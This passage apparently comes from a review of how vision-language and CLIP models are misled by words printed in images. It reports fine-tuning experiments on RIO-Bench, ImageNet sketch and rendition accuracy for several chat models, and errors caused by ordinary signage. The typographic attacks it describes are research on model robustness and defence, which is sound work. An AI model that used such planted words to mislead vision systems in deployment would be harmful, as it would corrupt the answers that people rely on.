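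### Training a model when to read

Waseda and colleagues also fine-tuned the six models on 16,000 examples. Training only on object questions with misleading words raised accuracy on such questions to between 95% and 99%, but made the models much worse at reading. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on the writing question fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. When half the examples were writing questions, object accuracy was nearly as high, and reading accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

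They conclude that the models learned when to use text, but there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gain. In the multiple-choice questions, the added word always names a wrong option, so a model can learn to read the word and reject that option. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-VL answered 98.0% of object questions correctly without an added word and 99.2% with the most confusing words. A model that ignored the word would not be expected to do better with it. Printing the correct object's name on some of the test photographs would show whether the model rejects whatever it reads.

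The team repeated the mixed training, adjusting only the language model or only the image encoder. Adjusting the language model raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on object questions with misleading words from 65.9% to 98.5%, while adjusting the encoder lowered it to 62.3%. This makes sense if the model has to relate the word to the question or the options, because the encoder receives neither. The result also suggests that defences built for CLIP's encoder are poorly suited to chat models that need to read text in images.

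### Sketches, sculptures and toys

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025), Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues tested chat models on ImageNet and its variants. They gave each model a list of all the classes and several pictures to classify at once. They included OpenCLIP H, a large public CLIP model, for comparison.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
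| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 93.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.5% | 66.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 49.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o is about as accurate as OpenAI's best original CLIP model on photographs, 7 points more accurate on sketches, and 4.5 points less accurate on ImageNet-R. On both sketches and ImageNet-R, it is far more accurate than the ResNet-101 in OpenAI's comparison. Chat models can evidently have the same kind of tolerance for renditions as CLIP.

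The low scores in the table mostly reflect trouble with the task as a whole. Llama 3.2 classified fewer than half of the sketches correctly, but it did barely better on photographs. o4-mini improved when it received fewer pictures at a time, so the scores also depend on how the models are prompted. All the chat models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do better.

*O3SLM* (2025) is more negative, stating that large vision-language models fail on abstract inputs such as sketches because they lack large-scale training on them. The disagreement may come partly from differences in the drawings and tasks. On ImageNet-Sketch, the model only has to name the object. A quick hand drawing may have less detail than the images in that dataset, and using one to find a matching photograph requires more than a class name.

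### Errors without an attacker

In nearly all of these tests, researchers chose the misleading words and placed them where a model would see them. There is much less evidence on ordinary use.

According to Iranmanesh and Liu, TidyBot's developers observed that CLIP sometimes named an object in the background instead of the one the robot was meant to classify. CLIP classifies everything in the crop and has no information about which object is the target. The cause resembles that of the three knives, although no misleading word was involved.

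RIO-Bench's unaltered photographs, which contain real signs, packaging and brand names, also provide some evidence about the effect of ordinary writing. The six models answered 92% to 97% of the object questions on these photographs correctly, so the writing seldom led them to a wrong option. But Waseda and colleagues chose the wrong options by their relation to the correct object, without regard to what was printed in the scene, so a sign or package would rarely name a wrong option. They also used CLIP to choose which object in a photograph was the correct answer, which favours objects that encoders of this type recognise easily.

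CLIP sometimes classifies an image by a printed word instead of the object, which could also cause errors in an image search or a product catalogue. For example, a photograph of a shop sign reading "Apple" could appear among pictures of fruit. None of these results measures how often such errors occur in practice.
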